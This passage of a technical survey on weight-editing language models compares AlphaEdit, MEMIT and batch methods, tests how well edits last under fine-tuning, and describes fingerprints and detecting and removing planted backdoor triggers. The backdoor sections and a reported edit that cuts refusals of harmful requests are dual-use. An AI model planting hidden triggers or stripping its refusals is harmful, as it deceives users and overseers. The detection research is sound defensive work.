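Editing several layers adds another problem, because a change to layer 4 alters the keys in layer 5. If layer 5 was edited earlier, that edit's gate was built for the old key, so the edit's strength on the trigger drifts. Edits confined to one feed-forward output matrix avoid this, because the key at a given token depends only on weights that come before that matrix.

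### Confining edits to unused directions

One way to protect existing knowledge is to allow only changes that have no effect on it. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix $K_0$. They then build a projection $P$ that removes every direction these keys use, so that $PK_0 = 0$. Multiplying any weight change $\Delta$ by $P$ gives

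$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0 + \Delta(PK_0) = WK_0.$$

The layer's output for every stored key stays exactly the same, however large $\Delta$ is. The directions that $P$ leaves available form the null space. With the new triggers' keys in $K_1$, the changes they need in $R$, and the keys of earlier edits in $K_p$, AlphaEdit's update is

$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = RK_1^\top P\,(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I)^{-1}.$$

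The $K_p$ term discourages the new edit from acting on earlier triggers, and the identity matrix keeps the update from becoming too large.

Suppose the stored keys use only the first of two neurons, so $P$ keeps only the second. In a first edit, the trigger receives a fraction $k^\top Pk/(1+k^\top Pk)$ of the wanted change. A trigger with the key $(1,3)$ gets 90% of an 8-point push, or 7.2 points, while a stored key such as $(1,0)$ gets none. A trigger with the key $(3,0.3)$ gets only 8%, because nearly all of its key lies in the protected direction. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) points out that the more a trigger resembles what the model already stores, the weaker the edit becomes.

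Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100:

| Model and method | Edited prompts | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B, unedited | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.2% | 18.6% | 83.1% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.6% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.8% | 96.4% | 75.5% |

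AlphaEdit did much better than MEMIT on Llama 3, but the edited model still scored more than 20 points lower on similar subjects than the unedited model. An exact guarantee covering those subjects would have prevented this drop.

### Why the guarantee is only approximate

*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) explains that real keys use every direction at least a little, so the true null space contains only the zero vector. AlphaEdit therefore treats directions with eigenvalues below a small threshold as unused. In the two-neuron example, suppose a stored key is really $(1, 0.1)$ and the threshold ignores the 0.1. The edit for the trigger $(1,3)$ then also applies 3% of its change, or 0.24 points, to that key. Thirty such changes in the same direction would add 7.2 points, enough to change the greedy output.

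Across 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the disturbance to stored keys grew steadily with AlphaEdit and was often larger than with MEMIT. AlphaEdit's advantage must therefore come partly from something other than perfect preservation.

One likely source is the $K_p$ term, which accounts for the keys of earlier edits. In *BetaEdit*'s experiments, adding it helped both MEMIT and AlphaEdit retain those edits and preserved general ability. The paper explains the second benefit by showing that, if successive updates don't cancel each other, the term keeps the total weight change smaller by stopping edits from accumulating in the same directions. Shrinking each update by doubling MEMIT's penalty for disturbing old associations, or by replacing the earlier keys with random ones, slowed the growth in total weight change somewhat but made the edits less successful.

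AlphaEdit is also limited by its sample of 100,000 facts. The projection protects only what those facts represent, and AlphaEdit computes it once, from the unedited model. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reproduced the original editing scores and then continued to 10,000 edits. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also lowered scores on tests of reading comprehension and common sense and changed which requests the models refused. AlphaEdit's advantage was not consistent across newer model families.

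Combining edits that different people made separately can break AlphaEdit's null-space constraint. *FedAlphaEdit* (Sugawara and Okada, 2026) divided 5,000 edits to GPT-2 XL among ten simulated institutions. Each institution's update stayed within the null space, but merging them with a rule designed for MEMIT put 14% of the combined update outside it. Edit success was 79.7%, compared with 97.1% when one editor made all the changes. A merging rule that matches AlphaEdit's formula closed most of the gap.

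### Do small edits get magnified?

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, argue that the structure of a model's activations makes weight edits inherently risky. A layer's activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. At layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the largest singular value of the activations was 40 million times the smallest. Ren and colleagues measure an edit's effect in each direction relative to the normal variation there:

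$$R_k = \frac{|c_k|}{\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}}.$$

Here $c_k$ is the change along direction $k$, and $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$ is the typical size of the activations in that direction over $n$ inputs. A change of 0.01 is 1% of the typical size in a direction where that size is 1, but ten times the typical size where it is 0.001. If $T$ edits each make the same change along the same direction, the total distortion is $T$ times that of one edit.

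The formula is sound, but a large $R_k$ is harmful only if later layers respond to that direction, and Ren and colleagues say it indicates a risk rather than a certain failure. Their evidence for harm is a correlation over a series of edits. Larger distortions went with lower success on the edited questions for both MEMIT (rank correlation −0.96) and ROME (−0.86). Distortion and success would tend to move together anyway, since both change as edits accumulate. With AlphaEdit, the correlation was weak and not significant (−0.20).

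The analysis also assumes that the main directions stay fixed, but the paper's measurements show that the weakest of them shift quickly. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) offers a different explanation, that edits interfere with the dominant directions of the weight matrix. Protecting those directions greatly reduced the growth in norm.

Ren and colleagues' editing tests, in which the models wrote freely and another model judged the answers, are more persuasive than the theory. After a full series of edits to Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaEdit gave the new answer to 69.5% of the edited questions but only 8.6% of questions that required using the new fact. The effect on general ability depended heavily on the method. In a version of Llama trained for step-by-step reasoning, ROME lowered average accuracy on reasoning tests by about 3 points after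 10 edits and to almost zero after 100, whereas AlphaEdit changed it very little.

### Solving all the edits together

In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu and colleagues compared sequential editing with batch editing, which solves for all the edits at once. They made 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B. When they applied the edits one at a time, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000, and the model lost the edited facts and its general language ability together. Batch editing still worked at 10,000.

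AlphaEdit may have failed earlier here than in the reproducibility study because of batch size. Suresh and Hariharan used batches of 100 in their main tests, so 3,000 facts would need only 30 updates. Liu and colleagues made a separate update for each fact and also required the new answer to be the model's top prediction.

Their main result is a sequential method that gives exactly the batch solution. For each new fact, let $k_i$ be the trigger's key and $r_i$ the change it needs, both measured in the original model. The batch solution for the first $j$ edits is MEMIT's formula, written with two running sums:

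$$\Delta_j = B_jA_j^{-1}, \qquad A_j = \lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{j}k_ik_i^\top + \lambda_2K_0K_0^\top, \qquad B_j = \lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{j}r_ik_i^\top.$$

Adding one more fact adds one term to each sum. Some algebra then gives the new solution in terms of the old one:

$$\Delta_{j+1} = \Delta_j + \lambda_1\,(r_{j+1} - \Delta_jk_{j+1})\,k_{j+1}^\top A_{j+1}^{-1}.$$

The earlier edits already add $\Delta_jk_{j+1}$ at the new trigger, so subtracting this term leaves the new edit to supply only what is missing. The matrix $A_{j+1}$ contains the keys of all the earlier triggers, so it steers the correction away from them. In the "ladder" and "lantern" example, a large $\lambda_1$ would bring the result close to the last column of the table. The method doesn't need to store the individual facts, because the two sums contain everything it needs.

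Liu and colleagues also derive limits on how large the edited matrix can become after $t$ edits:

| Type of sequential editing | Growth of the limit | Increase from 1 to 10,000 edits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores earlier edits | in proportion to $t$ | 10,000-fold |
| Includes earlier keys in the penalty | in proportion to $1+\ln t$ | about 10-fold |
| Matches the batch solution | constant | none |

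These are worst cases, and they assume that the keys and the required changes stay bounded, which stops being true as a model nears collapse. The methods ranked in the same order in experiments. Those that ignored earlier edits usually lasted a few hundred edits, and those that took them into account lasted thousands. After 6,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, the batch-equivalent method still succeeded on 96.4% of edited prompts. The best of six other methods scored 64.6%, and the remaining five scored zero.

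Rounding errors accumulate too. The fastest version of the method updates its previous result at every step, and its success rate on Qwen3-8B was 81.2% after 10,000 edits. A slower version that recalculates the weights from the original model each time scored 91.3%, the same as batch editing.

The equivalence is exact only if each layer's edits are independent of the other layers' edits, which isn't the case when MEMIT spreads an edit over several layers. In that setting, a version that used only target values from the original model scored 89.7%, slightly below the 92.1% for batch editing. Recomputing the values in the edited model raised the score to 93.8%. Finding new values in an already edited model is therefore not harmful if the method accounts properly for the earlier edits.

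### Is collapse unavoidable?

The batch results show that these layers can hold 10,000 edits without the model collapsing, so the sudden failures of sequential methods must come largely from how they combine the edits. This weakens Ren and colleagues' more general claim that degradation is largely independent of the editing algorithm. The linear growth they describe is a worst case in which every edit pushes a weak direction the same way. Batch editing computes the total change to fit all the edits while disturbing old keys as little as possible, so the errors don't have to build up in this way.

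However, the two papers' experiments don't contradict each other. Ren and colleagues did not test a batch-equivalent method. Liu and colleagues measured general ability with tests of sentiment, grammar, inference and broad knowledge, which do not require long answers or extended reasoning. Solving the edits together doesn't fix other weaknesses, such as the failures on paraphrases in Qwen3-8B and the difficulty of reasoning from a new fact.

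If an editor knows all the triggers in advance, solving for them in one batch is safest. If more arrive later, the editor can solve for the whole set again from the original weights, or use the batch-equivalent update.

### Keeping edits outside the original weights

Another way to avoid interference is to leave the original weights alone. GRACE stores a list of keys and replacement activations, and makes a replacement when the current activation is close enough to a stored key. WISE puts the edits in additional trained weights and decides for each input whether to use them. MEMOIR also adds weights, but assigns different edits to different parts of them. IKE puts examples of the new facts in the prompt. Liu and colleagues compared these methods with a batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit after 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B:

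| Method | Edited prompts | Paraphrases | Locality | Inference time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRACE | 100.0% | 13.8% | 21.6% | 0.55 s |
| WISE | 97.2% | 22.5% | 15.8% | 0.38 s |
| MEMOIR | 78.1% | 40.2% | 21.5% | 0.47 s |
| IKE | 100.0% | 51.2% | 21.1% | 1.28 s |
| Batch-equivalent AlphaEdit | 92.5% | 71.4% | 20.8% | 0.32 s |

The test is again probably responsible for the low locality scores, since GRACE barely affects other inputs and still scored 21.6%. GRACE's difficulty with new wordings matters less for a literal trigger such as "ladder", but the surrounding text can still change the activation that GRACE has to match.

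Retrieving facts as text can work better. SCR finds relevant facts in a store and adds them to the prompt. Ren and colleagues tested it on the reasoning version of Llama. After a series of edits, it answered 90% of both the original and the reworded questions correctly. AlphaEdit answered 46% of the original questions and 35% of the reworded ones correctly, and GRACE answered 38% and 3%. SCR slows every answer because the model has to search the store and read a longer prompt. With any of these methods, anyone who copies only the original weights gets the unedited model.

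## Do edits survive further training, and can they be found and undone?

Further training often weakens a forced output, even when it leaves the edit almost unchanged in the weights. Ownership marks have survived further training better than large batches of edited facts. Someone who inspects the weights can usually find a single ROME edit and often reverse it, but researchers have tried finding and reversing few other kinds of edit.

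### How a behaviour returns while the edit stays

Glass and colleagues tested edits that fold a steering direction into the weights. In five models with 3 to 14 billion weights, one edit reduced refusals of harmful requests and another shortened answers. They then trained copies of each edited model in two ways: supervised fine-tuning on 262,144 example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which a second model scored the answers. The averages were:

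| | Before the edit | After the edit | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of brief answers, in tokens | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

Most of the refusals came back, even though only about 0.1% of the fine-tuning examples, or some 260, were refusals. The paper's explanation is that an edit fades when the new data works against it, and few examples worked against brevity. That doesn't fit every model, since SOLAR's answers returned to their original length and Qwen's grew from 17 tokens to 27, compared with 31 before the edit. The two kinds of training also used different data, so the table doesn't show that reinforcement learning erases less of an edit.

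To check whether training had undone the edit, the researchers compared the edit's change to the weights, $E$, with the later change from training, $U$:

$$\text{rev} = -\frac{\langle U, E\rangle}{\lVert E\rVert^2}.$$

Here $\langle U,E\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries of $U$ and $E$. The result is 0 if training leaves the edit unchanged and 1 if it cancels the edit completely. It never exceeded 0.79%, even in SOLAR, where refusals returned in full.

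Both findings can be true because each logit is a sum of contributions. Suppose an edit adds 8 points to "violin" after "ladder", which puts "violin" 1 point ahead of "to". Training on ordinary text could then make another layer add 3 points to "to". "Violin" would fall 2 points behind "to", even though the edit still adds 8. Training favours any change that lowers the loss, and with millions of weights, many such changes have almost nothing in common with the edit.

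Glass and colleagues did not identify which weights brought the behaviour back. They measured only the types of matrix they had edited, so the cause could lie elsewhere, such as in the attention queries and keys. Their edits changed general tendencies, and they did not test a forced output on a narrow trigger.

### Edited facts under fine-tuning

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested edited facts in 254 combinations of model, editing method and training. The table shows success on 1,000 zsRE edits before and after fine-tuning on common-sense questions, either through LoRA's small added matrices or on all the weights:

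| Model and method | Before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.9% | 43.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1% | 54.5% | 24.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 51.4% | 46.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

The paper's conclusion that full fine-tuning removes more edits than LoRA is true only on average. In GPT-J, full fine-tuning did almost no harm to the edits. Results from one model therefore can't be used to predict how well edits will last in another.

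When an edit disappeared, the old answer did not always return. For example, one edit changed a workplace from Paris to Philadelphia, but after fine-tuning the model answered "London". The edits that lasted tended to have common target words, such as "English" and "piano", although this is based on a handful of examples.

An edit can fail even if later training never changes the edited weights. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2, Cheng and colleagues trained only the unedited layers, and success on CounterFact fell from 100% to 60.3%. A likely reason is that training the earlier layers changed the triggers' keys. In the two-neuron example of ROME, the gate gives full strength to the key $(1,1)$. If training moves the trigger's key to $(1,0.5)$, the strength falls to $0.2 + 0.8\times0.5 = 0.6$, and "violin" gains only 4.8 points instead of 8, which is less than the 7 it needs.

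A shifted key might also explain why AlphaEdit's edits were more fragile than MEMIT's. AlphaEdit stores its changes in little-used directions, and its gate depends on the small part of the key that lies in them, so even a modest shift could weaken the gate. Cheng and colleagues suggest instead that fine-tuning can freely overwrite those directions. But plain gradient descent changes them least, because the gradient for a matrix is built from the activations that pass through it.

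Freezing the right layers seems to help edits survive fine-tuning. In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) edited layer 1 of GPT-2 XL with ROME, then trained only the layers after a chosen point. When that point was layer 40, the model kept edited facts as well as it kept facts from its original training. With ordinary fine-tuning, it usually forgot more of the edited facts. Wen and Zhang also froze everything before the edited layer, so the triggers' keys could not change. This may explain why their result differs from the one for Llama 2, which lost edits even though its edited layers were frozen.

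### Ownership marks

A fingerprint, the secret phrase that identifies a company's model, has to survive whatever someone does to a copy. In *FPEdit*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used an AlphaEdit-style method to add ten trigger-output pairs to each of four models with 6 to 8 billion weights. In one example, "MODEL OWNER" produces "MICROSOFT". They took each key from the trigger alone, without random text before it, because the owner will always test exactly that prompt.

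They sampled ten replies to each trigger and counted a hit if the reply began with the target:

| Change to the marked model | Hit rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 100% |
| Full fine-tuning, three datasets | 98.3% |
| LoRA, three datasets | 99.6% |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits | 99.8% |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 99.5% |
| 20% of weights removed | 90.0% |
| Merged 8:2 with an unmarked model | 99.0% |
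| Merged 7:3 with an unmarked model | 58.0% |

The merging results come from Llama 2 alone, and the rest are averages over four models. Merging averages the weights of two models. If the second model is the unedited original, the merged matrix is

$$0.7\,(W + uv^\top) + 0.3\,W = W + 0.7\,uv^\top,$$

so the edit keeps 70% of its strength. A 12-point push would shrink to 8.4, still above the 7 points "violin" needs, but a 9-point push would shrink to 6.3 and fail. This could explain the sudden drop between 8:2 and 7:3, although the experiment used Llama 2's chat version as the unmarked model, so other weights differed too.

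These marks lasted much better than the edited facts. There were only ten of them, the test used the exact wording of the edit, and ordinary instruction data is unlikely to contain examples that contradict them. The trigger also had to be readable text. With nonsense strings, the method's hit rate was about 7% even before any further change.

Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *From Construction to Injection*, argue that such edits can still be fragile, and they build in two safeguards. Each trigger has several acceptable replies, so the mark survives if any of them does. The method also adds a penalty unless the target $y$ leads its strongest rival by a margin $\tau$:

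$$\max\Big(0,\ \tau - \log p(y) + \max_{t\neq y}\log p(t)\Big).$$

In the earlier example, 3 extra points for "to" defeated an edit that left "violin" 1 point ahead, but they would not defeat one that left it 5 points ahead. Average hit rates stayed at 75% or more after fine-tuning, rounding, pruning and merging. Accepting several replies suits an ownership mark, but it doesn't help someone who needs one exact output.

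*Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports similar durability for marks whose weights another network generates. The marks still worked after rounding, and most survived fine-tuning on general instructions and on medical conversations.

The good results after rounding may not apply to every edit. Glass and colleagues cite earlier work in which rounding restored knowledge that a model had been trained to forget.

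### The mark a rank-one edit leaves

An edit is easiest to find by comparing the edited model with the original. If nobody has trained the model since the edit, subtracting the old matrix from the new one leaves exactly $uv^\top$. Every row of this difference is a multiple of the same vector, a pattern that ordinary full fine-tuning is very unlikely to produce. Copying the old matrix back removes the edit completely.

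Youssef and colleagues studied the harder case, in which the inspector has the edited model but not the original version of the edited matrix. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered by size:

$$W' = \sum_i \sigma_i\, a_i b_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

The singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces, ordered by size. A ROME edit has to outweigh everything else the layer outputs about the subject, so it is often large enough to dominate the first few pieces. Suppose the original matrix has pieces of size 3 and 2, and the edit adds one of size 20 at right angles to both. The edit is then the largest piece, and dropping it restores the original matrix exactly. Real edits overlap with the original matrix, so they spread over several pieces, and dropping those also removes some of the original.

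In GPT-2 XL the largest piece was almost identical to the edit, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. In Llama 3 8B the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several pieces. Youssef and colleagues therefore dropped up to 15 pieces and checked whether the model's next token matched its answer before the edit. The table gives the best result for each model:

| Model | Pieces dropped | Original answer returned | Forced output remained |
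| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% |

Dropping anywhere from 11 to 15 pieces gave similar results. Removing the forced output was easier than recovering the old answer. In Llama 3, dropping 15 pieces did not lower scores on six general language tests.

A separate method recovers the forced output from the edited weights. The researchers made 600 edits with known outputs and put each edited matrix into the model in turn. They fed the model the same five meaningless tokens every time and trained one layer until the model produced the matching output. On new edits, the method recovered the forced output 99.4% of the time in GPT-2 XL, 96.5% in Llama 3 and 91.2% in Qwen2.5. For types of fact absent from the training edits, accuracy fell to 91.2% in Llama 3 and 87.5% in Qwen2.5.

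Both methods require the inspector to know which matrix to examine. Tracing the output also requires knowing the editing method, because the training edits have to resemble the one under investigation. The inspector doesn't need the original version of the edited matrix, but the experiments used an unedited model to make the 600 training edits.

Youssef and colleagues found a sign that helps locate the edited matrix in the two GPT models, but not in Llama 3. In the GPT models, a ROME edit pushes more than 80% of the matrix's rows in the same direction, which makes the rows unusually similar to one another. In Llama 3, the rows split about evenly between two opposite directions.

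The methods work less well on edits that are not rank-one. Tracing identified the output of 91% of MEMIT edits in Qwen2.5 but only 66% in Mistral 7B, and for AlphaEdit edits it succeeded only 2% to 3% of the time. Reversing AlphaEdit edits in Llama 3 required removing 2,162 pieces from each edited matrix, more than half of the total, and this restored 64% of the original answers. The check on general ability did not test the effect of removing that many pieces.

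### Reading a trained trigger from the weights

Subtraction is less informative after ordinary training, because training changes nearly every weight. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, developed a way to pick out the trigger from the other changes. The test models answered questions about capital cities and had been trained to agree with a wrong answer suggested by the user if the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:".

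The method needs the base model and at least six clean fine-tuned versions of it, but it never runs the suspect model. One clean version serves as the reference, and $\Delta W$ is the difference between the suspect's weights and the reference's. For each token $k$ in the vocabulary, the base model supplies $x_l(k)$, the typical input to layer $l$ when a text ends in that token. The raw score measures how strongly the weight difference responds to the token, averaged over the matrices that read the residual stream at that layer:

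$$s_l(k) = \text{average of } \lVert \Delta W\,x_l(k)\rVert.$$

Raw scores are nearly useless on their own, because any training of the same base model amplifies many of the same tokens. Scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore subtracts each token's average score among clean models and divides by its standard deviation there:

| Token | Raw score | Clean average | Clean standard deviation | Standardised score |
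| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "because" | 9 | 8.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| "ledger" | 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 6 |

In this invented example, "because" has the higher raw score, but only "ledger" is unusual for this model. The method takes each token's highest standardised score across the early layers and reports the top-ranked word or word fragment of at least three letters.

After fixing the method, Khilar applied it to 14 new models based on SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, with ordinary planted triggers. The method identified part of the trigger in every model, from vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens.

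The training data also contained decoys, phrases such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:" that shared a word with the trigger but were paired with honest answers. The method reported no decoy words for those 14 models, but it did for some others. For a model triggered by "Vortex mode:", it reported "phase", from the decoy "Vortex phase:". When the reference model had also been trained on prefixed prompts, the method reported decoy words in two of six cases. It also failed on every model that Khilar trained to suppress the statistic, so a clean result doesn't prove that a model has no trigger.

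### What removal costs

Khilar then used a rank-one edit to remove the reported token's direction from the first six layers. Across 17 models, the triggered behaviour fell from 100% to 14% on average. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 87% to 82%, and perplexity rose from 25.3 to 25.6. Most of the lost accuracy seems to come from one model for which the method had wrongly reported "capital". The averages imply that the edit to that model left the trigger working and reduced accuracy on questions about capitals to almost zero.

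Deleting the reported token from every prompt worked about as well as the weight edit. In six other models, it reduced the triggered behaviour to 5%, compared with 10% for the edit, and left accuracy unchanged at 88%. But this filter has to run wherever people use the model. One further round of clean training barely reduced the behaviour, leaving it at 99%, because the clean data never contained the trigger and so nothing in it counteracted the planted behaviour.

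Undoing the weight changes that reveal a trigger may not remove the behaviour, because other changes may be what makes it work. When Khilar restored every weight that the method reads to its base value, the trigger still succeeded 97% of the time. An edit that is found intact may also no longer work.

### Edits that nobody has tested

Youssef and colleagues inspected matrices immediately after the edit, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning hides the traces it leaves. Khilar studied triggers learned in training, in models with at most 0.5 billion weights, on one artificial task and with the token embeddings held fixed. Khilar also cites a different weights-only detector that separated clean from altered models perfectly at 1.5 billion weights but did only slightly better than chance at 7 billion.

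None of these studies covers handwritten neurons, edits to attention queries and keys, or edits written by language models. Anyone with the original model could at least find which weights had changed by subtracting one model's weights from the other's. It is also unknown how long such edits last. A handwritten neuron's gate takes its input from the residual stream, so training the earlier layers could shift that input and stop the neuron from firing, much as it can shift the key of an edited fact.
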